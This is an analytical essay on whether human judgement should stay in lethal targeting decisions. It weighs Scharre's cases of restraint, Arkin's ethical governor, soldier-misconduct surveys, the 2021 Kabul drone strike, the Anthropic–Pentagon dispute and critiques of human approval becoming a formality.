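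The sky is emptier than a street, which reduces the danger to civilians, but a weapon can still misidentify its target there. In a talk published as Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre pointed out that a large metal object deep under water is a military submarine and not a hospital, but that it may be one's own. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, one of which the system had mistaken for a missile.

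### Scharre's three roles and his cases of restraint

Scharre, a former Ranger, led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons. His CNAS report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2021) distinguishes three roles a person plays when a weapon selects and engages a target. As *essential operator*, the person performs a task the weapon needs in order to hit accurately. As *moral agent*, the person decides whether force is appropriate, for instance whether destroying the target is worth the harm to bystanders. As *fail-safe*, the person alters or stops the attack if the weapon malfunctions or the situation changes.

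All three roles appear in an incident from the Kosovo war. On April 17, 1999, two American F-15E aircraft set out to destroy a mobile radar in Serbia with a missile that a crew member steers using an infrared picture from its nose. The crew launched at coordinates from their operations centre. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the missile into an empty field. The recording showed a Serbian Orthodox church and nothing that reviewers could positively identify as a radar. The officer was needed to guide the missile, judged that a church should not be hit, and corrected an error from the operations centre.

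Better software may make the essential operator unnecessary without affecting the other two roles. Scharre said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a machine could probably learn to tell a rifle from a rake in a dark alley better than people can. It is harder to judge whether the man with the rifle is an enemy, because in some places civilians carry rifles against bandits, while a man with a shovel may have just buried a bomb.

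Scharre's best-known example of the moral agent comes from his own service. Early in the war in Afghanistan, his Ranger sniper team was watching for Taliban fighters from a mountaintop near the Pakistani border when a girl of five or six walked a long circle around them with some goats. She was reporting their position by radio. Fighters arrived soon after she left, and the gunfight roused the village and eventually forced the team to leave. When the team later discussed what to do in such a case, nobody suggested shooting the child. Scharre believes that the law would have allowed it, because she was scouting for the enemy, and that a machine programmed to follow the law would have killed her.

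The second claim goes too far. The law would at most have *permitted* the shot, so a law-abiding machine would fire only if somebody had also told it to attack everyone it lawfully could. A programmer could forbid it to fire at small children. The Rangers, however, needed no such instruction, so nobody had to anticipate a case like the girl's. They also came up with an alternative for next time, which was to detain anyone who approached and search them for a radio, something neither a drone nor its operator a thousand miles away can do.

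How much the team knew when they let her go also matters. In the talk, Scharre says they realised later that they had heard a radio, whereas Stanford News (2019) reports that they soon realised what she was doing. Sparing her was a much easier decision if they thought she might just be herding goats. The restraint also put the team at risk. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that holding back can itself be open to moral objection when it allows harm that a commander could foresee and avoid. If the fighters had killed a Ranger, the decision to spare her would have been no different, but fewer people would cite it.

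Stanislav Petrov, Scharre's other main example, was on duty in a Soviet bunker on September 26, 1983 when the early-warning system reported five American nuclear missiles on their way. Doctrine required him to report an attack. Petrov knew the satellite system was new and distrusted it, and he could not see why the United States would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles. He called the radar stations, which had detected nothing. By his later account, he still thought the odds of a real attack were about even, but he told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches.

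Petrov's case is mainly an example of a human acting as a fail-safe. He was trying to establish whether missiles were coming, which is a factual question. The moral part was deciding how to act at even odds, when a false report might start a nuclear war and failing to report a real attack would take away some of the few minutes the leadership had. The popular belief that he saved the world is a guess because, as CNAS acknowledges, nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

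Scharre holds that an automated system in Petrov's place would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do. His interviewer at 80,000 Hours asked whether a language model, which can reason about strategy and stakes, might have judged as well as Petrov. Scharre replied that it might, but he did not know how reliably. There are no recordings of real surprise nuclear attacks to train or test a model on.

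### Design, orders and the last few seconds

The weapons officer over Serbia made the decisive judgement three seconds before impact. Michael Santoro, a management professor, thinks this is the worst time to rely on human judgement. In the Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions*, he imagines soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat. They look at its movements, its timing and any unusual behaviour. Santoro argues that engineers can build these cues into a model if they are regular enough to guide a person, and that otherwise the person is acting on intuition under stress. A situation too unfamiliar for a model trained on extensive data will probably be too difficult for a tired operator as well.

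Santoro also thinks that leaders should decide in advance how to weigh missed threats against wrongful attacks. Suppose a government decides that killing an innocent driver is four times as bad as letting a rocket courier through. It should then allow a strike only when the probability that the driver is a courier exceeds 80%, because at 80% the one-in-five chance of killing an innocent driver is as bad as the four-in-five chance of letting a courier through. Building the threshold into the system makes it the same for every van. If operators set their own thresholds, one might fire at 60% and another might never fire.

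Designers and testers can find recurring errors, such as a program that confuses buses with army trucks, before they kill anyone, but they cannot correct for situations they did not imagine. In the earlier example of the van, the boy's arrival changes the balance of harms but not the probability that the driver is a courier, so a threshold set for the driver alone does not reflect the change.

A strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026 involved both sorts of error. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that Russia had trained a group of drones to find fuel canisters, and that their operators had no control over them in flight. Near a petrol station, one drone miscalculated its path and exploded beside three civilians running for shelter, killing them. Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime. A scrupulous designer could have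 ruled that out beforehand, but could not have known that those three people would be running past. An operator with a live picture might have turned the drone away, if there was time and the operator wanted to.

Commanders exercise judgement after a weapon is designed and before it attacks. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that the rule of distinction regulates how forces use weapons and not the weapons themselves, so the important decisions are when, where and within what limits to deploy them. A commander can send an autonomous weapon after submarines and keep it out of a city. Commanders are also better placed than operators to know what an attack would achieve, knowledge that Nolan said a weapon lacks. An operator watching the van, for example, may not know how badly the enemy needs those rockets.

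Some lawful strikes are unwise for reasons that don't appear on any screen. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes how, under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the force *could* strike lawfully and a policy adviser considers whether it *should*. A lawful strike may divide a coalition or turn a local community against the force that depends on it for intelligence.

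Experienced commanders can still disagree, however. In September 2003 the leaders of Hamas met in a three-storey building in Gaza. According to an essay by Shlomo Brody in the journal Sapir, Avi Dichter, head of Israel's internal security service, wanted to bomb it and thought the civilian deaths would be proportionate. Moshe Yaalon, the army's chief of staff, disagreed, partly because an earlier assassination had killed more than a dozen bystanders. Prime Minister Ariel Sharon sided with Yaalon and approved a smaller missile, aimed at the top floor. The meeting was on the ground floor, and the men escaped. Both advisers drew on long experience, and each cited his own family's history in the Holocaust to support his position. Brody declines to say who was right. He allows that a machine might reach equally defensible verdicts, but he would keep people in charge because a machine could not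 justify its verdicts afterwards or learn morally from them.

A commander giving orders cannot know who will later surrender or be incapacitated. Wood points out that the law protects any fighter who "should be recognized" as being in either state. Either a person or a machine at the scene has to recognise such fighters, or the commander has to restrict the weapon to situations where it cannot attack them.

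A person watching at the moment of attack can notice a surrender, a steeple or a boy, but is much less likely to notice an error that everything on the screen supports, as Ramos found. Santoro's criticism applies to operators who have no more information than the system. The weapons officer over Serbia had more information than the operations centre because he had a live picture of the church. Petrov also had other information, from the radar stations and his knowledge of American strategy. A last-moment check is therefore most useful when the person has a separate source of information, and least useful when the software that proposed the target also supplies the evidence for it.

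Santoro still wants people to watch the system as a whole and step in if its attacks start to drift from the expected pattern. The Patriot batteries show why this is useful. People were in the loop for both mistaken shootings and did not prevent them, but CNAS credits the operators with halting the system before it could repeat the error on other friendly aircraft.

Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, urges the Pentagon to define human judgement throughout the engagement process instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. An infographic, *The human element in decisions about the use of force*, similarly divides the human role into strategic, operational and tactical levels. But if judgement is divided this way, and the commander knows the value of the strike on the van while only the operator can see the boy, neither can weigh the two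 until they talk to each other.

### The developers' version

Anthropic made a more limited case for human judgement in its dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its AI model, Claude. On February 26, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* to give up two exceptions to that use, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He argued that the best AI systems were "not reliable enough" to power such weapons, and that without proper oversight, nobody could rely on them to exercise the "critical judgment" that professional troops show every day.

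Amodei did not reject fully autonomous weapons in principle. He wrote that they might prove critical to national defence and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. His reliability argument concerns what machines cannot yet do, so it applied to the models of February 2026 and has to be reassessed with each new generation. In a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, Scharre had asked which decisions need human judgement "not because machines cannot make them, but because they shouldn't". An argument of that kind would still apply however much the technology improved.

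According to Amodei, the Pentagon threatened to enforce its demand for "any lawful use" by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk and by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to force the company to remove the safeguards. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* reports that the Pentagon also assured Amodei it did not want to use Claude for either excluded purpose, but the two sides could not agree on wording that would hold if the Pentagon changed its mind. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on the two exceptions.

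Judging by these statements, the two sides disagreed less about whether a person should decide for now than about who could guarantee it. Restricting the AI to lawful uses would not have guaranteed that a person decides, because Directive 3000.09 lets senior officials approve autonomous weapons. But Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and a supplier that forbids lawful uses restricts those decisions. Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford professor of digital ethics, told Channel 4 News that neither party should set the moral limits, which are a matter for international law.

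Defense Secretary Hegseth went ahead with the supply-chain label, Anthropic sued, and the military continued to use Claude in its war with Iran. Neither exception covered decision support. Summers writes that the Maven system, running Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets in that war, but a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News that Claude did not draw up target lists. Whichever account is right, the safeguard Amodei defended left the quality of human review to the Pentagon.

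### The cases nobody records

Amodei gives no evidence that troops show the expected judgement every day, and such evidence is hard to find. Heller (2023) complains that critics of autonomous weapons imagine an idealised fighter who perceives accurately and understands rationally. Stories of restraint encourage this, because people retell extraordinary cases such as Petrov's and rarely write about routine shifts on which an officer approves forty targets.

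Suppose software recommends 1,000 strikes, 50 of them wrongful, and operators block 20 of the wrongful strikes and 60 of the justified ones. Each of the 20 wrongful strikes they prevented could become a story like Scharre's. But the operators also approved 30 wrongful strikes and let 60 legitimate targets go, some of whom will kill people. Anyone who hears only the 20 stories cannot tell whether the operators did more good than harm. Even with complete records, someone would have to decide which strikes were wrongful, and Dichter and Yaalon could not have agreed on how to classify the Gaza meeting.

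Defenders of human judgement can reply that a single case is enough to show that a person can supply something the system lacks, such as a view of the church or a sense that a five-missile attack is implausible. They can add that the stories were never meant as statistics. The argument from answerability doesn't depend on how often people are right either. Ramos also can't be accused of telling only success stories, since he chose to publish a failure.

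The strength of this reply depends on the stakes and on how often the decision comes up. A nuclear warning centre may see one serious false alarm in a decade, and catching it could justify employing every officer who ever worked there. But a force may attack dozens of vans in a week, so a few memorable refusals are not enough to make the case there. The defenders would need to know how often operators are right when they refuse and how often they approve attacks they should have stopped.

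## The case that human fighters fail too and machines could do better

Ronald Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* starts from a low opinion of how people behave in combat. Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, does not expect any robot to be perfectly ethical in battle. But he is convinced that robots can do better than soldiers, because he thinks it "unrealistic to expect normal human beings" to obey the laws of war amid the horror of combat, even after training. On this view, critics who compare a machine with Petrov or Scharre's sniper team should instead compare it with the average soldier who would otherwise be holding the gun.

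### What a robot would not feel

Arkin's case rests largely on a robot having no life to protect. Suppose a soldier at a checkpoint sees a car coming too fast. If he waits to be certain and the driver has a bomb, he dies. If his commanders count his death and the death of an innocent driver as equally bad, the reasoning behind Santoro's threshold lets him fire as soon as a bomb is more likely than not. A robot can wait, and if the army stands to lose only a machine, killing an innocent driver might be 99 times as bad as waiting too long, which would raise the threshold to 99%.

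But this advantage comes from keeping soldiers out of danger. A remote-controlled robot would do that just as well and leave the decision to its operator.

Arkin also expects robots to be free of anger and of what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, the tendency under stress to fit new information into the story one already believes. He thinks this tendency contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots should in time have better sensors than people and combine information from more sources, faster. Robots, even unarmed ones, could also watch the soldiers beside them and report violations, and soldiers who knew this might behave better.

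Arkin also counts reluctance to kill among soldiers' failings. He cites S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian, who wrote that only 15% of 400 men interviewed in the Second World War had fired at the enemy during an engagement, although 80% had had the chance. Historians have since cast serious doubt on Marshall's figures. If he was right, most soldiers had an inhibition against killing that a robot would lack unless somebody built it in.

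### How the ethical governor would check an attack

Arkin's proposal for keeping a robot within the law is the ethical governor, software that sits between the robot's ordinary control program and its weapons. The name comes from the device that stops a steam engine running too fast. Arkin and two colleagues built a prototype and ran it in a simulator, where a drone hunted enemy troops and vehicles. Whenever the control program proposed an attack, the governor went through these steps:

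1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". Each possible target comes with a label, such as combatant, and a degree of certainty, which must exceed a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. A single match blocks the attack.
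3. It looks for an obligation, meaning an order that positively requires an attack on this kind of target. If it finds none, the drone holds fire.
4. It starts with the most effective weapon and searches for a release point that would destroy the target, break no prohibition and do the least harm to bystanders and buildings.
5. It checks that harm against a table. Someone has rated the military need to destroy the target from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 allows no collateral damage, 2 allows low damage, 3 and 4 allow medium damage, and 5 allows high damage. If the harm is too great, the governor tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon passes, the drone does not attack.

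Let λ be the certainty that the target is a combatant, τ the threshold, *H* the expected harm to civilians and their property, and *L*(*n*) the most harm the table allows when the need is *n*. The drone may fire only if λ ≥ τ, no prohibition applies, at least one obligation applies, and *H* ≤ *L*(*n*).

In one simulation the drone found enemy troops at a funeral. The control program proposed an attack, but the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a parked taxi. The orders required attacks on convoys, so the governor searched for a place to drop a 500-pound bomb. It found one that spared both buildings but might kill whoever was in the taxi. The rating allowed that risk, so the drone was free to attack.

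The software made neither moral decision here. Whoever filled in the table had already decided that a convoy of that importance was worth a taxi passenger's life, and the designers described the values they used as purely hypothetical. Likewise, if the sensors detected the boy in the rocket courier's van, the governor would add him to the expected harm, and the van's rating would determine whether he lived. The governor would check for the chance that he might get out at the next corner only if a programmer had provided for that.

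The prototype also left out the hardest part, which is determining whether the target is a combatant. The governor received "The target is a combatant" as an input with a number attached, and the designers called it a major assumption that sensors could produce such a number reliably in the confusion of war. In the van case, producing that number would require settling who the driver is, which is the whole dispute. Arkin lists telling combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems" that remain, along with translating the law into a form a machine can use and settling who is responsible.

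The design still kept people involved. The governor evaluated an attack only while someone had authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. Operators could override some constraints, and changing those that encoded the law of war required two keys.

### What American troops in Iraq reported about themselves

Arkin relies on the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006) for evidence on soldiers. The commanding general in Iraq had requested a study of his troops' mental health, and a small team carried it out between August 28 and October 3, 2006. The sample included 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, according to the Army news release *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007). Earlier surveys in the series had not included questions about ethics.

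About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated non-combatants by unnecessarily damaging Iraqi property or hitting or kicking someone. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, a later article by Army doctors Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), breaks down the soldiers' answers and gives slightly higher figures. In its table, 13% of soldiers reported damaging property needlessly, 6% reported hitting or kicking a non-combatant, and 37% reported insulting or cursing non-combatants to their faces. Eleven per cent said that members of their unit "modified" the rules of engagement to get the mission done, and 6% said that members ignored the rules.

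The troops' opinions drew more attention than their conduct. The table below gives the survey figures cited by the campaign group Human Rights First, Arkin and the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

| Share who agreed or answered yes | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| All non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
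| Torture is acceptable to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| I would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |
| I would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| I have faced an ethical situation and not known how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Warner and colleagues give 44%, rather than 55%, as the share of soldiers in the same survey who were willing to report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. Even at 55%, nearly half the soldiers would not commit to reporting it. This matters for relying on human operators, because an operator who sees a colleague approve a bad strike also has to be willing to say so.

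Soldiers who had seen a lot of combat were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated someone as soldiers who had seen little. The same was true of very angry soldiers and of those who screened positive for a mental health problem. Arkin adds that losing a member of one's team was associated with more violations. He also quotes a study of Vietnam veterans in which everyone who had been in heavy combat had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of non-combatants, compared with a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat. Because that measure counts witnesses together with those who took part in murder, the increase with combat exposure is more informative than the percentages themselves.

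In *Unethical Battlefield Conduct Reported by Soldiers Serving in the Iraq War*, Wilk, Bliese and colleagues (2013) tried to separate these influences by calculating how strongly each was associated with misconduct, on a scale where 0 means no association. Aggression scored 0.30, witnessing atrocities 0.14, fighting 0.13 and post-traumatic stress disorder 0.04. This fits Arkin's view that anger is a large part of the problem and that a machine without it would have an advantage. It fits badly with the assumption that soldiers with a lot of combat experience are morally reliable, although soldiers in heavy combat also have more opportunities to do wrong.

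These are all self-reports. Soldiers may hide crimes even in an anonymous survey, and a few may boast. The questions about conduct also count people rather than decisions, so a soldier who kicked one man in nine months of daily patrols counts the same as one who did it every week. The survey therefore can't show how often a soldier facing a civilian does wrong, which is the rate needed to compare soldiers with a machine. When the findings came out, the acting Army surgeon general, Major General Gale Pollock, said troops were not acting on the opinions they reported, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. That is a fair warning against reading the 17% as a count of people who shoot civilians, although some troops had also admitted to misconduct.

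The survey also measured something different from what Arkin wants to replace. Kicking a prisoner and smashing a family's furniture are things infantrymen do at close quarters. The people who approve drone strikes sit at screens, often far away, and have not just lost a friend to the man they are watching. Arkin thinks distance has its own danger, "numbed killing", in which it becomes easy to forget that the target is a person. The survey cannot show whether he is right, because its respondents were on the ground in Iraq.

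### Kabul, August 2021

The American drone strike in Kabul on August 29, 2021 is a better guide to how people at screens fail. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. Intelligence reports warned of another attack and mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. A strike team found one and followed it by drone for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation and spent the day giving colleagues lifts and collecting water. The team mistook his water containers for explosives. When he pulled into the courtyard of his home, they fired a Hellfire missile that killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

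General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first called it a "righteous strike". The Pentagon admitted the mistake on September 17. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, then reviewed the case. He found no violation of the law and blamed the mistake on confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. The team had decided that the Corolla was the one in the reports, so it read everything the driver did as preparation for an attack. Said also found that the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though he thought the child was easy to miss in real time.

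The team had training, hours of video and several people watching, so a lack of time to look does not explain the failure. The car posed no danger to the team themselves. They feared for the people at the airport, and a robot in their place would have had the same reason to hurry. Of Arkin's arguments, the one about scenario fulfilment fits this case best. A program that kept a running estimate of the probability that this was the right car, and lowered it for each innocent explanation, might have avoided becoming as convinced as the team did.

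A machine might also have done no better. The team's mistake was to label Ahmadi a combatant, and in Arkin's design the governor starts work only after that label is assigned. Software trained to look for white Corollas, suspicious stops and heavy containers would have found all three. A machine might have done better at spotting the child. Detecting a small figure in a courtyard is a narrow task that a computer can do without fatigue, and an alert two minutes before launch could have stopped the strike. But the same alert would help a human team just as much. Said also proposed a human remedy, which was to have someone in the strike cell whose job was to challenge the others' assumptions.

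A single disaster, like a single act of restraint, is a poor basis for comparing people with machines. A fair test gives both sides the same problems. A small Marine Corps exercise attempted something like this by giving 20 targeting problems to a human targeting cell and to a person following fixed rules. With only 20 problems, one side could get 17 right and the other 14 by luck alone. And because the rule-follower was a person, the exercise tested whether fixed rules can replace a group's discussion, but not whether a machine could recognise the facts to which the rules apply.

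### Heller on the imaginary soldier

Heller, a professor of international law, thinks we should expect people to fail as they did in Kabul. Psychologists have documented for decades how biases, emotions and physical limits distort human decisions, and danger and uncertainty make most of these problems worse. Heller draws on this research to argue that critics idealise human fighters. He thinks it is only a matter of time before machines comply with the law of war better than soldiers "ever have or ever will".

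He also denies that a machine decides whom to kill. It applies targeting rules that people gave it, so whoever chose the kinds of people and objects it would attack has made the decision to kill. This answers Sparrow's complaint that nobody has decided on the death, but only if deciding to kill a kind of person counts as deciding on the death of each person killed.

Heller doesn't think compassion is a good argument for human soldiers. He says the law of war doesn't require it, and that it does little good in combat compared with the harm done by anger and stress. Compassion can also lead to bad outcomes. Heller could have cited the goatherd girl in Afghanistan, since sparing her put Scharre's team in a gunfight.

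Heller proposes replacing meaningful human control over each use of a weapon with "meaningful human certification", in which people would judge whether the weapon is reliable before it is deployed, much as regulators do for an aircraft. The objection to autonomous weapons that he takes most seriously is that democracies may start more wars if wars kill fewer soldiers and civilians, which is a separate concern from moral judgement. He adds that most weapons of the past century have also had this effect.

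Heller is right that machines should be compared with real people, but his evidence that soldiers reason badly under fire does not show how well a machine would reason. The claim that it is "only a matter of time" is a forecast about engineering. All the psychology in his article could be correct even if machines made different mistakes just as often.

### A case for development that doesn't need better machines

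In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Erich Riesen argues that autonomous weapons would be worth having even if they followed the law of war no better than weapons with a human in the loop. Bradley Strawser, one of Purves's co-authors, had defended drones on the principle that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death. Riesen extends this principle to psychological and moral risk. Drone crews in Nevada are in no danger of being shot, but they can still suffer trauma or the guilt of having killed the wrong person.

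Riesen uses "moral risk" to mean the risk of becoming blameworthy. If an autonomous weapon kills a civilian unjustly, the blame may fall on engineers, testers, commanders and regulators instead of one young soldier, and Riesen thinks it is better spread out. He compares blame to pain, where one person bearing a hundred units is worse than a hundred people bearing one unit each, because the badness of pain rises faster than its amount. If the badness of blame rose with the square of its amount, for example, one person bearing 100 units would produce a badness of 10,000, while a hundred people bearing one unit each would produce a total of 100.

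The arithmetic works, but it counts blame only as a burden on those who bear it, and blame is also useful to other people. An officer who knows that the deaths will be on his conscience has a reason to look at the video again. Riesen accepts that diluted responsibility may make drone pilots careless, but replies that it cannot affect a machine. It can still affect the hundred people who build and test the machine, because each has only one unit of blame to fear. And Ahmadi's surviving relatives, who wanted someone to answer for the strike, would gain little from learning that a hundred people were each slightly at fault.

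Riesen's other argument is that using machines could spare the people under attack. A state should use non-lethal means when it can do so without unnecessary risk to its soldiers, but it seldom can. If machines replaced the soldiers, the state would no longer have that reason to use lethal force. Riesen mentions an engineer's idea for a "dream machine" that would target weapons instead of the people carrying them, so a civilian who keeps a rifle for protection would lose only the rifle. He acknowledges that remote-controlled machines offer the same benefit, so his case for autonomous ones also needs the argument about sparing operators.

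Riesen argues that the weapon does not need moral judgement, so it does not matter if such judgement cannot be codified. In his view, people judge beforehand what counts as surrender and how much civilian harm is acceptable, and whether a machine can carry out those judgements reliably is an empirical question. He therefore opposes a ban on development now, but does not conclude that armies should use the weapons, all things considered. One can accept this modest conclusion and still insist on a human operator for every weapon that exists today.

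### Crimes that a machine would commit on request

Arkin mostly attributes wrongdoing in war to soldiers losing control, but his own list of reasons why people kill civilians is wider. It includes revenge and recklessness, but also genocide, punishing a population to make it comply, killing civilians because it helps the war effort, and removing those who might fight later. The last four are policies that leaders adopt calmly and order others to carry out, and an army of machines without anger would still carry them out.

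Arkin writes that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence, but the machine does not need to think that way if the person who programs it does. The governor would block an ordered attack on a hospital as long as the prohibition on hospitals stayed in its memory, and a government that wanted the hospital destroyed would hold both keys.

Human soldiers sometimes refuse to go along with atrocities. At My Lai in 1968, while American troops were killing hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, a helicopter pilot named Hugh Thompson landed between the soldiers and a group of survivors, told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked, and had the villagers flown out. Most of the soldiers there took part or did nothing to stop the killing, so the episode also supports Arkin's low opinion of people. But a leader who relies on human soldiers has to consider that a few may act as Thompson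 did and that others will witness what happens. Obedient machines would free him from these concerns, unless they keep records he cannot erase.

The governor handles unforeseen cases better than one might expect of a rule-follower. The drone fires only when an order requires it, so it holds fire in any situation that no order covers. The danger is that an order may also cover situations in which the drone should not fire. "Attack convoys", for example, covers a convoy whose crews are trying to surrender in a way the sensors do not recognise. Narrower orders would reduce such errors but let more real targets go.

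### Better soldiers instead

Many of the causes of war crimes that Arkin lists are things an army can change without robots: poor training, unclear orders, weak leadership after too much turnover, and too few troops. *Engaged Leadership and Battlefield Ethics*, a paper on soldiers' conduct in Iraq, names low levels of training and poor unit discipline as key signs of misconduct. According to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), the US Senate drew a similar lesson from the 2006 survey and asked the Pentagon for ways to improve ethics training.

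By mid-2007 the Army still had no systematic programme. In a new survey, 14% of soldiers admitted to needless damage and 6% to hitting or kicking, almost the same as before. The commander of one division then ordered training for all his troops. Each leader taught the leaders directly below him, down to the smallest units, in 60- to 90-minute sessions built around clips from war films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. Soldiers discussed what the characters should have done and how it applied to their own patrols.

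Warner and colleagues surveyed soldiers from one brigade of about 3,500 before and after the training. The share who admitted to needlessly damaging property fell from 13.6% (54 of 397) beforehand to 5.0% (21 of 421) about three months afterwards. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36% to 59%.

An hour and a half of film clips costs much less than a robot. But the study had no untrained brigade for comparison, and violence in Iraq was falling over the same months. Since the amount of combat was the best predictor of misconduct, less fighting could account for part of the drop. The soldiers' own commanders had also just told them how to behave, so the soldiers knew which answers were expected. Even if the answers were accurate, four in ten soldiers were still unwilling to report mistreatment. However, human nature did not change in half a year,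 so the results do cast doubt on Arkin's claim that it is the obstacle.

### One error in every machine

Soldiers mostly make errors of judgement independently of one another, but weapons running the same software all make the same mistakes. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack 5% of the vans they stop, each for his own reasons, and a machine wrongly attacks only 2%, always because it mistakes water containers for explosives. Across the country, the machine is safer. But in a district where the pipes have failed and every family fetches water by van, it may attack all of the vans, possibly within an afternoon. Arkin and Heller frame the comparison as an average over many cases, which hides this risk.

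The same uniformity makes errors easier to fix. Once engineers discover the problem with water containers, they can correct it in every weapon at once, while an army has to teach each new recruit. The harm done before the correction depends on how quickly somebody notices the error, which is why the operators who shut down the Patriot batteries after two mistaken shootings were useful.

Machines can also inherit human failings. In *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, French and Lindsay (2022) answer Arkin with evidence that programs pick up the prejudices of the people who make them. In one experiment they describe, video game players had to decide as fast as possible whether to shoot a man holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a wallet or a phone. Players were more likely to mistake an unarmed man for an armed one if he was Black, and more likely to miss a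 gun if the man holding it was white. Black players showed the same pattern. Heller could use this result as an example of human bias, but French and Lindsay argue that if people like these label the pictures from which a weapon learns, it will have the bias too, and users may trust it more because it looks objective.

They also worry that officers who no longer make hard decisions about force will get worse at making them and less inclined to question the machine. Ethics training in many armed forces aims at habits of character, and habits need practice. If Arkin's robots were introduced gradually, with people kept on to handle whatever the software could not, those people would get less and less practice before a difficult case reached them.

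## The case that human approval becomes a formality

Officials who defend AI-assisted targeting usually say that a person makes the last decision. The moderator of the Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* noted that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had said this about his own command. Some critics accept that a person makes the last decision but think this matters little. In their view, a capable and experienced officer can approve every strike without exercising any moral judgement, because the system has already determined what she sees, what her options are and how long she has.

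Congress heard a version of this argument on September 16, 2026. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Three months earlier, Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) warned that the speed and scale of AI-assisted attacks put accountability at risk, and called on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the targeting cycle. These warnings are opinions, some from groups that campaign for restrictions.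 The weight they deserve depends on how approval is supposed to lose its value.

### How an operator loses the decision

The simplest way for human approval to become a formality is for the operator to run out of time. Suppose an officer reviews 40 files in an eight-hour shift, which gives her twelve minutes for each. If new software raises the number to 400, she has 72 seconds. That may be long enough to confirm that a white van matches its description, but not to consider whether the driver is a civilian. If she spends ten extra minutes on the van, about eight other files go unread. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that AI leaves less time for decisions because it processes information faster than any human team can. Commanders also have reasons to keep reviews short. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* describes a fear,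 sharpened by competition with China, that hesitation may become a strategic liability.

More time would not help if the file contained only the software's conclusions. A post on the ICRC's blog objects that people cannot properly understand how an AI system reaches its decisions. That is a real difficulty, but officers don't know how an analyst's brain works either, and they can still ask him what he saw and what he left out. A file that shows the van's three stops at launch sites and omits forty stops at houses and cafés is accurate, but it makes a baker look like a courier. Software may also estimate the harm to civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists weighing expected civilian harm among the decisions into which armed forces are integrating AI. An operator who gets both the value of the target and the likely civilian deaths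 from one system has little to check either against.

Operators usually have the authority to refuse, at least formally. But suppose our officer rejects the van, which the software scored at 92, and that evening a rocket kills six people. She will be on record as having overridden a warning. If she approves the strike and the driver turns out to be the baker, she will be on record as having followed a system her own force had bought, tested and told her to use. This difference can affect her decision even if nobody threatens her.

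Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that the interface of a decision-support system can also create a "moral buffer", a psychological distance that lets users detach themselves ethically from their actions. Cummings expects this to be worse when users see the interface as a legitimate authority, because they can then feel that the computer made the decision.

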